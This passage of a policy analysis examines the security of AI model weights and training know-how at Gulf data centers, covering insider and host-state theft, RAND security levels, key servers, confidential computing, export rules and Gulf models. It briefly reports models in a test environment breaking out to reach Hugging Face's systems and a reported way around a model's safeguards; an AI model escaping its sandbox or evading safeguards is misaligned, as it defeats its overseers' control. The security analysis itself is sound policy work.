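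**Insiders** already have some of the access they need to steal weights. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it from a copy Mistral had provided. An insider could also leak weights from a Gulf site if staff of the landlord, the cloud operator and the developer can all reach the machines.

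**The host state** can get access without breaking in. Its police can enter the building, and its officials can order a local company to cooperate and keep quiet about it. They can also pressure foreign technicians, whose residence permits they control. In the UAE, the national security adviser already controls G42. The country has also hired skilled hackers. In 2021, three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges over hacking work for an Emirati company. The case is evidence of hacking capability but not of a plan to steal models.

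In normal times, the host country has little to gain from stealing model weights. Emirati ministries can already use OpenAI's models as customers, and the country could lose its chip deliveries and favorable export status if a theft were discovered. A stolen copy becomes more attractive if the host fears losing access, or wants to change the model in ways the developer would refuse. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* warned in 2025 that Gulf states might even try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to them. An open seizure would give the developer a chance to react, unlike a secret copy.

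Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", in which the host country agrees that data on a site falls under American law. Saudi Arabia published a draft law for such arrangements in April 2025. An agreement like this would give the operator legal grounds to refuse a court order, but it would not stop an intelligence service from secretly copying the weights.

**A third state working through the host** might recruit a technician, place a supplier or ask a friendly official for help. China is the main concern. In 2025 Lawfare noted alleged links between G42 and China's military and intelligence services. G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, but to an investment vehicle that the same national security adviser controls. Abu Dhabi's online government services platform also relied on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud. Chinese companies therefore have more ordinary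 business contacts in the Emirates than they would have around a site in Ohio, though this doesn't show that a Chinese agent is in a data center.

China and the host may also need each other's help to steal the weights. China has excellent hackers but no right to enter a data center in Abu Dhabi. The host can enter, but it may lack the skill to get readable weights out of a protected machine.

### Security levels

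*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights. It gives developers a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| RAND level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
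| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets apply to an attacker who starts outside the building. A host state that starts inside can skip some of the most expensive steps, so a government with a level 3 budget might succeed against defenses that would stop a foreign agency with a much larger budget. So a developer that reaches level 4 security in Virginia cannot assume that the same equipment and rules will provide it in Abu Dhabi.

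Later standards followed RAND's approach. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends security levels for particular dangerous capabilities and relates those levels to RAND's scale. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for AI developers asks them to state which attackers they intend to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. Developers decide how far to plan for other attackers.

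Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter security standard. The company said the standard should stop most non-state attackers, but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state programs that target the company. This level of protection is close to RAND's level 3 for outsiders and below it for insiders. A host government can attack directly or turn an ordinary employee into a well-supported insider, so the standard leaves out two of the attackers that matter most on a Gulf site.

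### Keys held abroad

Suppose OpenAI wants to run a model in Abu Dhabi. It encrypts the weights in the United States and sends the encrypted file, but keeps the key on a server in the United States. Anyone who intercepts the file or steals a disk from the storage room gets data they cannot read. When a machine in Abu Dhabi starts up, it requests the key from that server. The server releases the key only after checking that the machine is approved and is running approved software. The machine then decrypts the weights and loads them into memory.

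This gives the developer some control in a crisis. If the host took over the building, the developer could stop releasing keys, and machines that lost power couldn't load the model again. It also helps during an emergency move after an air strike, because unapproved machines get no key. But the site can't restart without a working connection to the United States.

Keys held abroad do not protect weights that are already in memory. Smith acknowledged in 2024 that Microsoft could not yet encrypt weights in use and that promising methods were at least a year away.

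### Confidential computing

Chipmakers address this threat with confidential computing, which Nvidia offers on its recent data center GPUs. The processor creates secret keys inside the chip, blocks the machine's administrator from reading data in the protected area, and encrypts data before it leaves that area. It also signs a report on the software it is running, so the key server abroad can check the machine before releasing any keys. The administrator can still switch the machine off but should see only encrypted data.

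Research in 2025 and 2026 found that someone with physical access to a machine can get around confidential computing on widely used processors with fairly inexpensive equipment. This matters less on a US-operated campus, where an attacker must first get past the American company's guards and cameras, than on a host-operated campus, where the attacker may be the operator that employs the guards. Confidential computing still makes theft harder on a host-operated campus, because the operator has to tamper with hardware instead of typing a command, but a developer should not rely on it alone.

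*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that hardware for checking compliance only needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than prevent it. That is a sensible standard for counting chips or measuring computing time, since an inspector who finds a broken seal can still demand an explanation and stop the next delivery. It is a poor standard for weights, because the copy may be in another country by the time anyone finds the broken seal. Evidence of tampering protects weights only if it triggers an immediate response, such as erasing the machine's memory when somebody opens the case.

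### How long a copy takes to send

A developer can also make it difficult to get the weights out of the building. The 2.8-terabyte model comes to 22.4 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it depends on the speed of the line:

22.4 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes

22.4 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 224,000 seconds, or about 2.6 days

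At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could finish copying the weights before security staff had investigated the first alarm. At 100 megabits a second, the staff would have a weekend to notice the transfer. At 1 megabit a second, the transfer would take more than eight months, and the model might be out of date by the time it finished.

A site that answers questions in text can work with a low limit on outgoing data. If it produces a million tokens a second and each token takes up about four bytes, its answers need only 32 megabits a second. A thief who used that whole allowance would need about eight days to copy the weights out, and users would get no answers in the meantime. Using only 1% of it to avoid attention would take more than two years.

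Real sites send more than text. OpenAI's Emirati service doesn't offer image generation, which keeps traffic down, but some of its customers can use voice. OpenAI also notes that work such as logging users in, routing requests and analyzing usage may be done outside the UAE, so the site needs permanent links to systems abroad. The safest design gives the machines that hold the weights one narrow exit for answers and sends everything else over separate connections. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8, which halves the sending time but usually loses some quality.

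These limits don't stop someone from copying the weights onto a disk and carrying it out. A 4-terabyte drive fits in a shirt pocket. The machines therefore need blocked ports, and the operator has to search people as they leave and destroy old disks on site. Whoever controls the building decides whether to take these precautions.

### Two people and a locked room

Under a two-person rule, no employee can reach the weights alone. One person requests access, another approves it, and the system records both. The rule protects well against a single thief or a lost password, but poorly if both people work for the same Gulf company and receive the same order from its owner. A developer can fix this by requiring that one of the two be its own employee, based outside the host country.

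Background checks on staff are also harder in the UAE than in the United States, because most UAE residents are foreigners and a check may depend on records from several countries. Checks also do little to predict how someone will respond if an official threatens to cancel their family's residence permits. It is safer to give local staff no access to the weights. They can replace cables, pumps and failed servers while the developer's employees administer the software from abroad.

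OpenAI has promised to approve everyone with access to its models. Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* reports that Cisco is to supply "zero-trust" network security for the site, which checks every request, even those from inside the building. But Epoch AI believes that G42 will own the chips there, even though OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the site. If the contracts let G42 inspect or repair its property and don't exclude the machines that hold weights, its technicians could be alone with those machines for legitimate reasons.

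According to the Federal Register text of the July 2026 export rule, the eight approved American companies may import security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, for their Emirati data centers without individual licenses. G42 can get the chips without a license but not this equipment, so a host-operated site could have more trouble importing some of its security cameras than its chips.

### From the diffusion rule to no rule

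The diffusion rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to control exports of model weights themselves. It created a new control category, 4E091, for closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and required a license to send their weights to any country, according to JD Supra. That training threshold is about twice what 8,000 Blackwell chips could do in three months, by the calculation for Moonshot's European talks. The rule also covered some weights that developers produced abroad on chips made with American technology. It did not cover open-weight models.

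A large exception weakened the rule's control on closed weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could export closed weights without a license, except to countries under an arms embargo. OpenAI or Microsoft could probably have used this exception to place a model in Abu Dhabi. The control would have mattered more if G42 had wanted to export a powerful model of its own. The Trump administration abandoned the control with the rest of the rule in May 2025.

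### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to obtain a license before providing its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

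Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Someone had reported a way to get around Fable's safeguards and use it to search software for weaknesses. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, a model with the disputed capability has since been running in the UAE, where OpenAI chose to deploy it.

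The government lifted its restrictions in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff work on it again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models the following week. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed among other things to proactively look for security problems and deal with them.

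The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two claims of authority, one based on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and the other on a rule about goods that might end up with foreign military intelligence. Neither had been used before to require a license for every foreigner in the world. The letter also treated online access to a model as an export, contrary to BIS's long-standing advice on cloud services. A customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order.

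The directive concerned access and wasn't a response to stolen weights, but while it was in force, Anthropic would have needed a license to place either model in Abu Dhabi. Now that Lutnick has withdrawn it, BIS appears to have no published control specifically on closed weights. American developers decide for themselves which models to send to the UAE and how to protect them, subject to their contracts, the terms of chip licenses and the older rules on dangerous users.

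The episode may also have made theft more tempting. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contract that helped them. They advise smaller states to seek guaranteed access and more control over the machines that run the models. For Abu Dhabi, this is reasonable protection in case Washington sends another letter. For the developer, it gives the host more control over machines that hold a full copy of the weights, and a better reason to keep that copy if access ends.

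### Are American sites any safer?

Defenders of the Gulf projects can reply, with good support, that a determined state could steal the same weights in the United States. Nevo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that developers could not yet reach RAND's level 5 and would need years and government help to do so. Anthropic did not claim that its 2025 standard would stop state programs aimed at the company. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a test environment it had believed was isolated had found an unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. No weights were stolen in their account, but a developer that misjudges how isolated its systems are at home may do so abroad as well.

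The reply is strongest for attacks over the network. If Chinese hackers can enter a developer's main systems in California, where its newest models and all its training records are, they have little need for a partial selection in Abu Dhabi. The extra risk from the Gulf copy is then smaller, though it doesn't disappear. Let p be the chance that someone steals a model from the American sites in a given year and q the chance of a theft from the Gulf site. If the two are independent, the Gulf site adds:

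(1 − p) × q

If p is 10% and q is 5%, both invented figures, the Gulf site adds 4.5 percentage points to the risk of theft. If p is 50%, it adds 2.5 points. Weaker security at the American sites reduces the risk that the Gulf site adds, but that added risk becomes negligible only when p is close to 100%.

The reply is much weaker for physical access. A foreign agency that wants to attach equipment to a server in Ohio has to get people past the guards in a country where the FBI is looking for them. In Abu Dhabi, the host's own security service would be the one looking, and it might be stealing the weights itself or helping whoever is. American authorities can also compel a company to hand over a model, but the United States isn't trying to keep American models from its own government. Moving a copy to the Gulf therefore gives at least one more state easy physical access, however good the developer's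 security is in California.

A developer can reduce this extra risk by sending the Gulf only models whose theft it could tolerate. OpenAI's first Emirati service came close to that policy because it started with GPT-5.2, which was already old, but the company replaced it with newer models within two months.

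## The spread of training know-how

Someone who learns how a developer trained a model can build the next one, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model, which will be out of date in a year or two. Adamson (2025), in *The UAE’s Trump-Era AI Strategy*, recounts that Republican lawmakers were already worried in July 2024 that chip shipments to the UAE might give China access to American know-how as well as technology.

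Much of this know-how is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge sharing at work, gives examples such as the reasons behind a design, the memory of past failures and unwritten rules of thumb.

### Four parts of know-how

| Part | Where the knowledge is | What an operations-only site teaches | What joint model development adds |
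|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and running a large cluster | Partly published, partly in manuals and technicians' experience | A lot | Little |
| Keeping a long training run stable | Partly published, partly in private logs and people's heads | Some, if local staff handle failures during training | A lot |
| Data and post-training recipes | Mostly in secret documents and code | Almost nothing | Whatever the partner shares |
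| Research judgment | In people's heads | Nothing | Some, slowly |

Much of the work of running a large cluster is dealing with broken parts. Meta reported that unexpected faults interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3.1 model 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, on 16,384 H100s. At the same failure rate per chip, a job on 35,000 chips would stop about every 90 minutes, and one on 400,000 chips about every eight minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, the larger job would hardly advance. Operators have to learn to spot a failing chip early, switch to a spare and restart quickly. Companies publish a good deal about cluster design, but technicians learn how a particular building behaves by working in it.

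A training run can also go wrong when every chip works. Developers watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text and should fall over time. Sometimes it jumps, and the model may not recover. Google described one remedy in its 2022 paper on the PaLM model, whose loss jumped on about twenty occasions during training. After each jump, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data. A newcomer can learn the standard remedies from such papers, but they are less help in telling whether a strange loss curve comes from a bad chip, bad data or a programming error.

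Data and post-training recipes are the most secret part of training know-how. They specify which texts to use and in what proportions, and how to train the model further so that it follows instructions or reasons through a problem. OpenAI withheld these details when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and developers of closed models now publish little about them. Recipes are much easier to smuggle out than weights. At 1 megabit a second, a 10-megabyte folder of code takes 80 seconds to send, while a 2.8-terabyte model would take more than eight months. Limits on outgoing data therefore do almost nothing to protect recipes.

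Research judgment is the ability to choose which experiment deserves thousands of chips for a week and to guess which promising small-scale results will fail at a larger scale. People acquire it mainly by working with someone who already has it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, argues that experts' time therefore limits how fast such knowledge spreads. Even written instructions usually take some experience to interpret.

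### What people learn on a Gulf campus

OpenAI's Emirati service runs finished models, so its site has no training runs for local staff to learn from. If OpenAI's employees also administer the software from abroad, as the safest arrangement for protecting weights requires, the local technicians learn about power, cooling and replacing servers. This knowledge would help them build the next data center, but they would learn very little about how OpenAI trains a model.

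Host companies learn more when they operate the campus themselves. Engineers at G42 or Humain then schedule the jobs, tune the network and deal with failures. If a tenant trains a model there, these engineers can see how many chips the run uses and how often it stops, but they don't learn the tenant's training recipe unless they can read its files.

In joint development, engineers from both sides work on the same code and see the failed experiments as well as the successful ones. This can happen without a Gulf campus. In 2023 the chip company Cerebras agreed to build a series of supercomputers for G42, starting with one in Santa Clara, California. Cerebras, a G42 subsidiary and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi used that machine to train Jais, an Arabic and English model, so the Emirati researchers gained the experience on hardware that stayed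 in California.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-backed research institute in Abu Dhabi, needed even less help. It trained its Falcon 180B model in 2023 on up to 4,096 GPUs in Amazon's cloud, using training software its own team had written. TII's researchers gained most of the know-how by doing the work.

Other partnerships are harder to assess. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, but the announced terms covered cloud services, infrastructure and a developer fund, not joint training of frontier models. Humain and Luma announced in November 2025 that they would develop models trained on Arabic and regional data. This work could teach Humain's staff a lot about data and post-training, depending on how many of them work on the models and how much of Luma's code they are allowed to read.

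### People, universities and tools

Seconded engineers can pass on the most valuable knowledge, because they bring judgment as well as documents. An American company can limit what they share by choosing their projects, but local colleagues who solve problems with them are bound to learn something. Joint ventures make such contact permanent and give the host's managers a say in what the engineers work on.

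Local hires are more likely to take know-how to a third country. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated there, compared with over 50% in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% in the United States. Many of the UAE's AI workers came for a job and can leave for another, and the war with Iran has given them more reason to do so.

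The Falcon team shows how quickly this can happen. Several of its members left to found Adaptive ML, a startup in Paris. The lead author of the paper on Falcon's web data moved to Hugging Face, the American company that hosts open models, and helped publish a larger dataset and the methods for building it. These departures took know-how from Abu Dhabi to France, and the publication then made some of it available to anyone online. These cases are too few to show where most departing engineers go.

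The same pattern is common among American laboratories. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the people behind frontier models as a small, dense network whose moves between companies spread knowledge. OpenAI, for instance, drew heavily on Google Brain, Google's former AI research group.

But *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that AI knowledge often depends on the company where somebody learned it, so even skilled workers may struggle to apply it elsewhere. An engineer who knows the fault patterns of Nvidia racks in Abu Dhabi would have to learn many new ones on Huawei's hardware. General habits, such as testing every server before a long training run, would transfer easily.

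University partnerships often spread knowledge on purpose. MBZUAI worked with Cerebras and the American company Petuum on LLM360, a project that released training data, code and intermediate checkpoints so that others could study the whole training process. The university also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2025, where it can hire people from nearby American companies. Neither activity depends on how many chips are in Abu Dhabi.

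Know-how can spread through shared tools without personal contact. A developer's private software for finding faulty chips or restarting a training run reflects lessons from earlier failures, which a host engineer can study if given the source code. The developer reveals less by installing only the finished program. Many of the basic tools, including the PyTorch framework, are already public.

### The reports about G42 and Huawei

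The most serious public allegation about technology passing from the Emirates to China is that G42 provided Huawei with technology that helped extend the range of two Chinese air-to-air missiles. US intelligence learned of this in 2022, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. Sources said the technology included software for optimizing the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew of any military use, and the company may not have broken any law.

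G42 denies the allegation. *화웨이, 中미사일 사거리 확대 기여”…美, 중-UAE 밀착 우려* (김) quotes the company as saying that it never gave proprietary or protected technology to Huawei or the Chinese military. G42 added that its relationship with Huawei, a former supplier, ended in October 2023.

If the report is right, technical knowledge passed through an ordinary business relationship, without anyone shipping a chip. But flight software has little to do with training language models, and neither account identifies the technology as American. The alleged transfer also happened before G42 broke with Huawei.

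Other reports concern AI more directly but are less specific. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that US intelligence believed Beijing was using its relationship with G42 to seek American technology and AI research. This doesn't establish that China obtained either.

Commerce Department staff also warned the Trump administration in 2025 that Emirati companies working with G42 employed executives who had previously worked for, invested in or done business with Chinese technology firms, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Politico report. Such ties make it easier for know-how to spread, but a former job at a Chinese company is weak evidence of disloyalty.

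### How much do Chinese laboratories still have to learn?

Chinese developers can reasonably claim to know most of this already. In 2024, researchers from ByteDance and Peking University described training a model on 12,288 GPUs at 55% utilization, compared with the roughly 40% that Meta reported for Llama 3. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, published the same year, gives the architecture, the training schedule and methods for saving computing power. DeepSeek also wrote that the run had no loss spikes it couldn't recover from. A company with this record, or one that can train Kimi K3, would learn little about checkpoints from a technician in Abu Dhabi.

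*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues more broadly that AI knowledge spreads too openly for restrictions to contain it. It cites innovation on H800s, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market that the United States later restricted, and the 65.7% of foundation models in 2023 that were released openly. But that percentage counts models of every quality, and a developer can release weights without explaining how it made them.

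Chinese engineers may lack experience with extremely large clusters. ByteDance's paper covers about 12,000 chips, while American companies have built clusters of more than 100,000. Export controls have given Chinese engineers fewer chances to practice at that size on the best hardware, and a 1 GW Gulf campus would offer such practice. But someone who learned to run 400,000 Blackwells would need a similar number of chips in China to use all of that knowledge there. The know-how would become more valuable if Huawei's production grew or smugglers brought in many more chips.

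Chinese developers probably lag further behind on the latest post-training recipes, which would help them immediately. But an American company has no need to keep the recipes at a site that only serves users. By the comparison test, they are most exposed where the researchers who write them work, mainly in California. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer there with copying confidential files on the company's AI chips and cluster software while he was secretly involved with Chinese companies.

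A foreign intelligence service also does not need to approach suppliers in the Gulf. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* (Swan, Haberman and colleagues, 2026) reports that American officials considered an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with access to Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia replied that customers like Megaspeed receive ordinary business information and no sensitive trade secrets.

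An operations-only campus adds little to what leading Chinese laboratories can learn. Joint development adds more if an American company shares a training recipe it would otherwise keep at home. In both cases, the host gains much more than those laboratories do because it starts with fewer experienced people.

### What export law covers

American export law controls some information as "technology", which broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use a particular item. eCFR's *Regional stability* shows that the technology entries for advanced computing are tied to specific chips and computers. Nvidia's unpublished chip designs are clearly controlled technology. A method for mixing training data is not tied to any listed chip or computer, so a developer can normally teach it to an Emirati engineer without a license.

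Knowledge of how to run a cluster is a borderline case. The regulations treat information as "use" technology only if it covers all of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Instructions for operating an AI server don't qualify on their own, although a complete service manual might. Published information is outside the regulations, as is most research that scientists are free to publish.

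Even the diffusion rule's control on model weights, now repealed, did not cover the methods used to train them. Most training know-how therefore needs a license only if it goes to a prohibited user or supports a prohibited use, such as a model for Chinese military intelligence.

Controlled technology can be exported without crossing a border. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that releasing it to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents and some other protected groups are exempt. If the release happens abroad to a citizen of a third country, the regulations call it a "deemed reexport". Berkeley Lab's guide for its scientists, *Above EAR99*, gives unpublished manuals, lab notes and technical meetings as examples of how a release can happen.

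Suppose an American engineer has a controlled chip design. Explaining it to an Emirati trainee in California is a deemed export to the UAE, and explaining it to a Chinese colleague in Abu Dhabi is a deemed reexport to China. Emailing it from California to a company in Abu Dhabi is an ordinary export.

For AI chips, the law treated these acts differently, at least until the November rule. The text in force in June 2026 exempted deemed exports and deemed reexports from the license requirements for advanced computing items. The engineer therefore needed a license to email the design but not to explain it to either colleague, although other rules on prohibited users still applied.

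The November rule has made that exemption less useful in practice. Its new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies includes the software and technology associated with the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That control is in a different part of the regulations, so the older exemption does not obviously apply to it.

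The Strategic Trade Authorization also covers deemed exports to UAE nationals at Emirati government agencies and the eight approved American companies, according to the Federal Register text. An Emirati engineer at Microsoft or the Ministry of Defense may be able to receive controlled information about satellites or semiconductor packaging without an individual license. Engineers at G42 and Core42 cannot, because those companies lack this authorization.

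The exclusion matters less for AI than it seems. Most training know-how never needed a license, and G42's own approval covers the items in the advanced computing provisions, which include both the chips and the technology for them. As worded, the rule would even let Nvidia give G42 unpublished chip designs without a license, though Nvidia has obvious commercial reasons not to.

It is less clear whether the research institutes TII and MBZUAI count as government agencies or fall under the exclusion for state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees. That depends on each institute's legal status and funding.

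### Vetting and limits on joint work

Adamson recommended in 2025 that Washington make thorough personnel vetting a condition of every chip shipment to the UAE. G42 has accepted something similar before, giving the American side the opportunity to check its data centers and staff, according to *WSJ*, NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language summary of the Wall Street Journal report. Vetting can reveal an engineer's second employer or undeclared tie to a Chinese supplier, but it can't predict that an honest employee will accept a better offer in three years.

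Washington now has fewer ways to require such checks because the July rule lacks the security conditions of the earlier licenses, as Just Security points out. In November, BIS also ended its Data Center Validated End-User program, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under that program, BIS reviewed a data center before approving it to receive chips.

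American companies can do more to protect their know-how through how they divide the work. They can keep training code and data recipes off Gulf sites that only run models for users, and give host engineers finished programs instead of source code. In a joint project, they can share older training methods and keep current research in a separate system. This reduces what the partner learns, but a partner that gets only old methods may look for another company that shares more.

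The strongest argument against banning joint work is that if American companies refused to train Emirati engineers, Chinese companies would have an opening to return, and they and the Emiratis would then learn from each other. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained the company's break with Chinese suppliers by saying "We cannot work with both sides", according to Fortune (2023). Six months later, White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra defended Microsoft's partnership with G42 on the grounds that it had pushed out Huawei, as Fortune (2024) reported.

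Washington could instead ask for limits on parallel work with China. Lawfare proposed that Gulf companies receiving American chips should have to cut their operations with Chinese firms. To protect know-how, it might be enough to bar engineers who work on an American company's training code from working on a Chinese developer's project at the same time. This narrower condition would not affect investments, including the stake that Saudi Aramco's venture arm took in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024.

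An employer has few options once an engineer resigns. Emirati law lets companies bar departing employees from competing for up to two years, which California law generally does not allow. Such a ban may delay a move between two companies in Abu Dhabi, but an Emirati court can do little about an engineer who has already started work in Shenzhen.

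## The growth of the Gulf states' own AI capability

The Gulf states can become capable AI developers without anyone smuggling a chip or stealing a model, and the deals are partly meant to help them do so. BIS said in the Federal Register that the July 2026 rule was meant to help trusted Emirati organizations get sensitive American technology, and that it expected a better-equipped Emirati military to support American interests in the region. This risk could grow considerably between inspections, and an inspector might still have nothing to report because every chip was in place and every tenant was following the rules.

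Critics worry about three outcomes. A Gulf company might train frontier models, meaning models about as capable as the best American ones. A Gulf government might use AI for surveillance or war. Washington might also lose bargaining power as more of the world's computing moves to the Gulf. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of chips, while a surveillance program can run on a few servers. The loss of bargaining power depends mostly on how much losing a Gulf site would hurt American companies.

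### What Gulf laboratories have built

The most capable model a Gulf laboratory has published is probably K2 Horizon, which MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) released on 3 September 2026. The Emirati state news agency's report, WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), describes a family of six models, the smallest of which could run on a watch. The flagship has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. IFM compares it with other models in IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the download page for a compressed version. These are some of the results, in percent:

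| Test | K2 Horizon | GLM 5.2 (Zhipu, China) | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools in banking tasks | 34.0 | 34.6 | 31.1 | 37.3 |
| Working in a computer terminal | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 87.3 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Expert questions from many fields | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Research-level physics | 8.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 16.9 |

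K2 Horizon comes close to the others on the banking tasks and science questions but does much worse on research-level physics. The two American models in the table are also not their developers' strongest.

The best Gulf model, K2 Horizon, is well behind the leading Chinese open models and further behind the American frontier. *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives it 31 points on a general intelligence index, against a median of 18 for open models of similar size. In September 2026 the same company gave 58 points to Claude Opus 5.5, then the leading American model, and the Chinese company Xiaomi cited a score of 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The scores may come from slightly different versions of the index, but the gaps are too large for that to explain them.

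Emirati customers who want a stronger model than K2 Horizon can already use GPT-5.6 Luna on machines inside the UAE. K2 Horizon's advantage for Abu Dhabi is that no foreign company or government can withdraw it, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models overnight in June 2026.

A year before K2 Horizon, the university's researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to reason through problems (*K2-Think*, 2025). They chose it because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so they could see what their own method added. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of Gulf AI strategies, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras were partners in the project, and no contract seems to have prevented the use of a Chinese model. G42 had by then removed Chinese hardware from its data centers, but it evidently did not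 see Chinese weights as the same problem.

The university has since replaced the Chinese base model with its own. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) presented a model trained from scratch that, by the team's account, beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and came close to the newer Qwen3-235B. In January 2026 the university built its next reasoning model on K2-V2, and MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* called it "fully sovereign". Other Gulf organizations may still prefer Chinese open models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. A ministry that has trained one on its own records would have to repeat the training to switch, so some dependence on Chinese technology could remain after the Chinese servers are gone.

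The other Gulf model lines are smaller. In 2025, TII followed Falcon 180B with Falcon-H1, whose largest version has 34 billion parameters, and in January 2026 it released Falcon H1R, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Saudi Arabia's data authority started the ALLaM line of Arabic and English models and built most of the early versions on Meta's Llama 2. Humain took over ALLaM and in August 2025 launched a chatbot based on a 34-billion-parameter version. These models are useful to Arabic speakers and to companies with little hardware, but they are far behind frontier models.

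A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the gap. If IFM trained K2 Horizon on as much text as Moonshot used for Kimi K2, the training took about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. The 35,000 chips in G42's first license could do that in less than a day at 40% utilization. Even if failed runs and experiments took twenty times as much computing, the whole project would need under three weeks. Skilled staff are probably scarcer than chips. IFM has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris and doesn't say on its download page where it trained the model, so a tighter limit on chips for the UAE might not have prevented K2 Horizon.

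### How many chips a frontier developer needs

In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, then both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested how many chips should concern US policymakers. If the aim was to keep frontier development in the United States, they considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years manageable. They thought more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale sites, and more than a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

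The reported terms of the Emirati deal can be compared with these thresholds. The UAE was to import up to 500,000 chips a year, with one fifth going to G42. Over two years that gives:

500,000 × 1/5 × 2 = 200,000 chips

200,000 × 2.5 = 500,000 H100-equivalents

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy use the ratio of 2.5 for Nvidia's GB200. Nvidia gives that name to a unit with two GPUs, so the ratio only makes sense per GPU. BIS's performance scores give a slightly lower ratio of about 2.3, which would make G42's share around 460,000 H100-equivalents, still above the 400,000 threshold and far below a million.

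| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents, at 2.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| G42's first license | 35,000 | about 88,000 |
| G42's reported share over two years | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Humain's stated need over four years | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Stargate UAE at its full 1 GW | about 430,000 | about 1.1 million |

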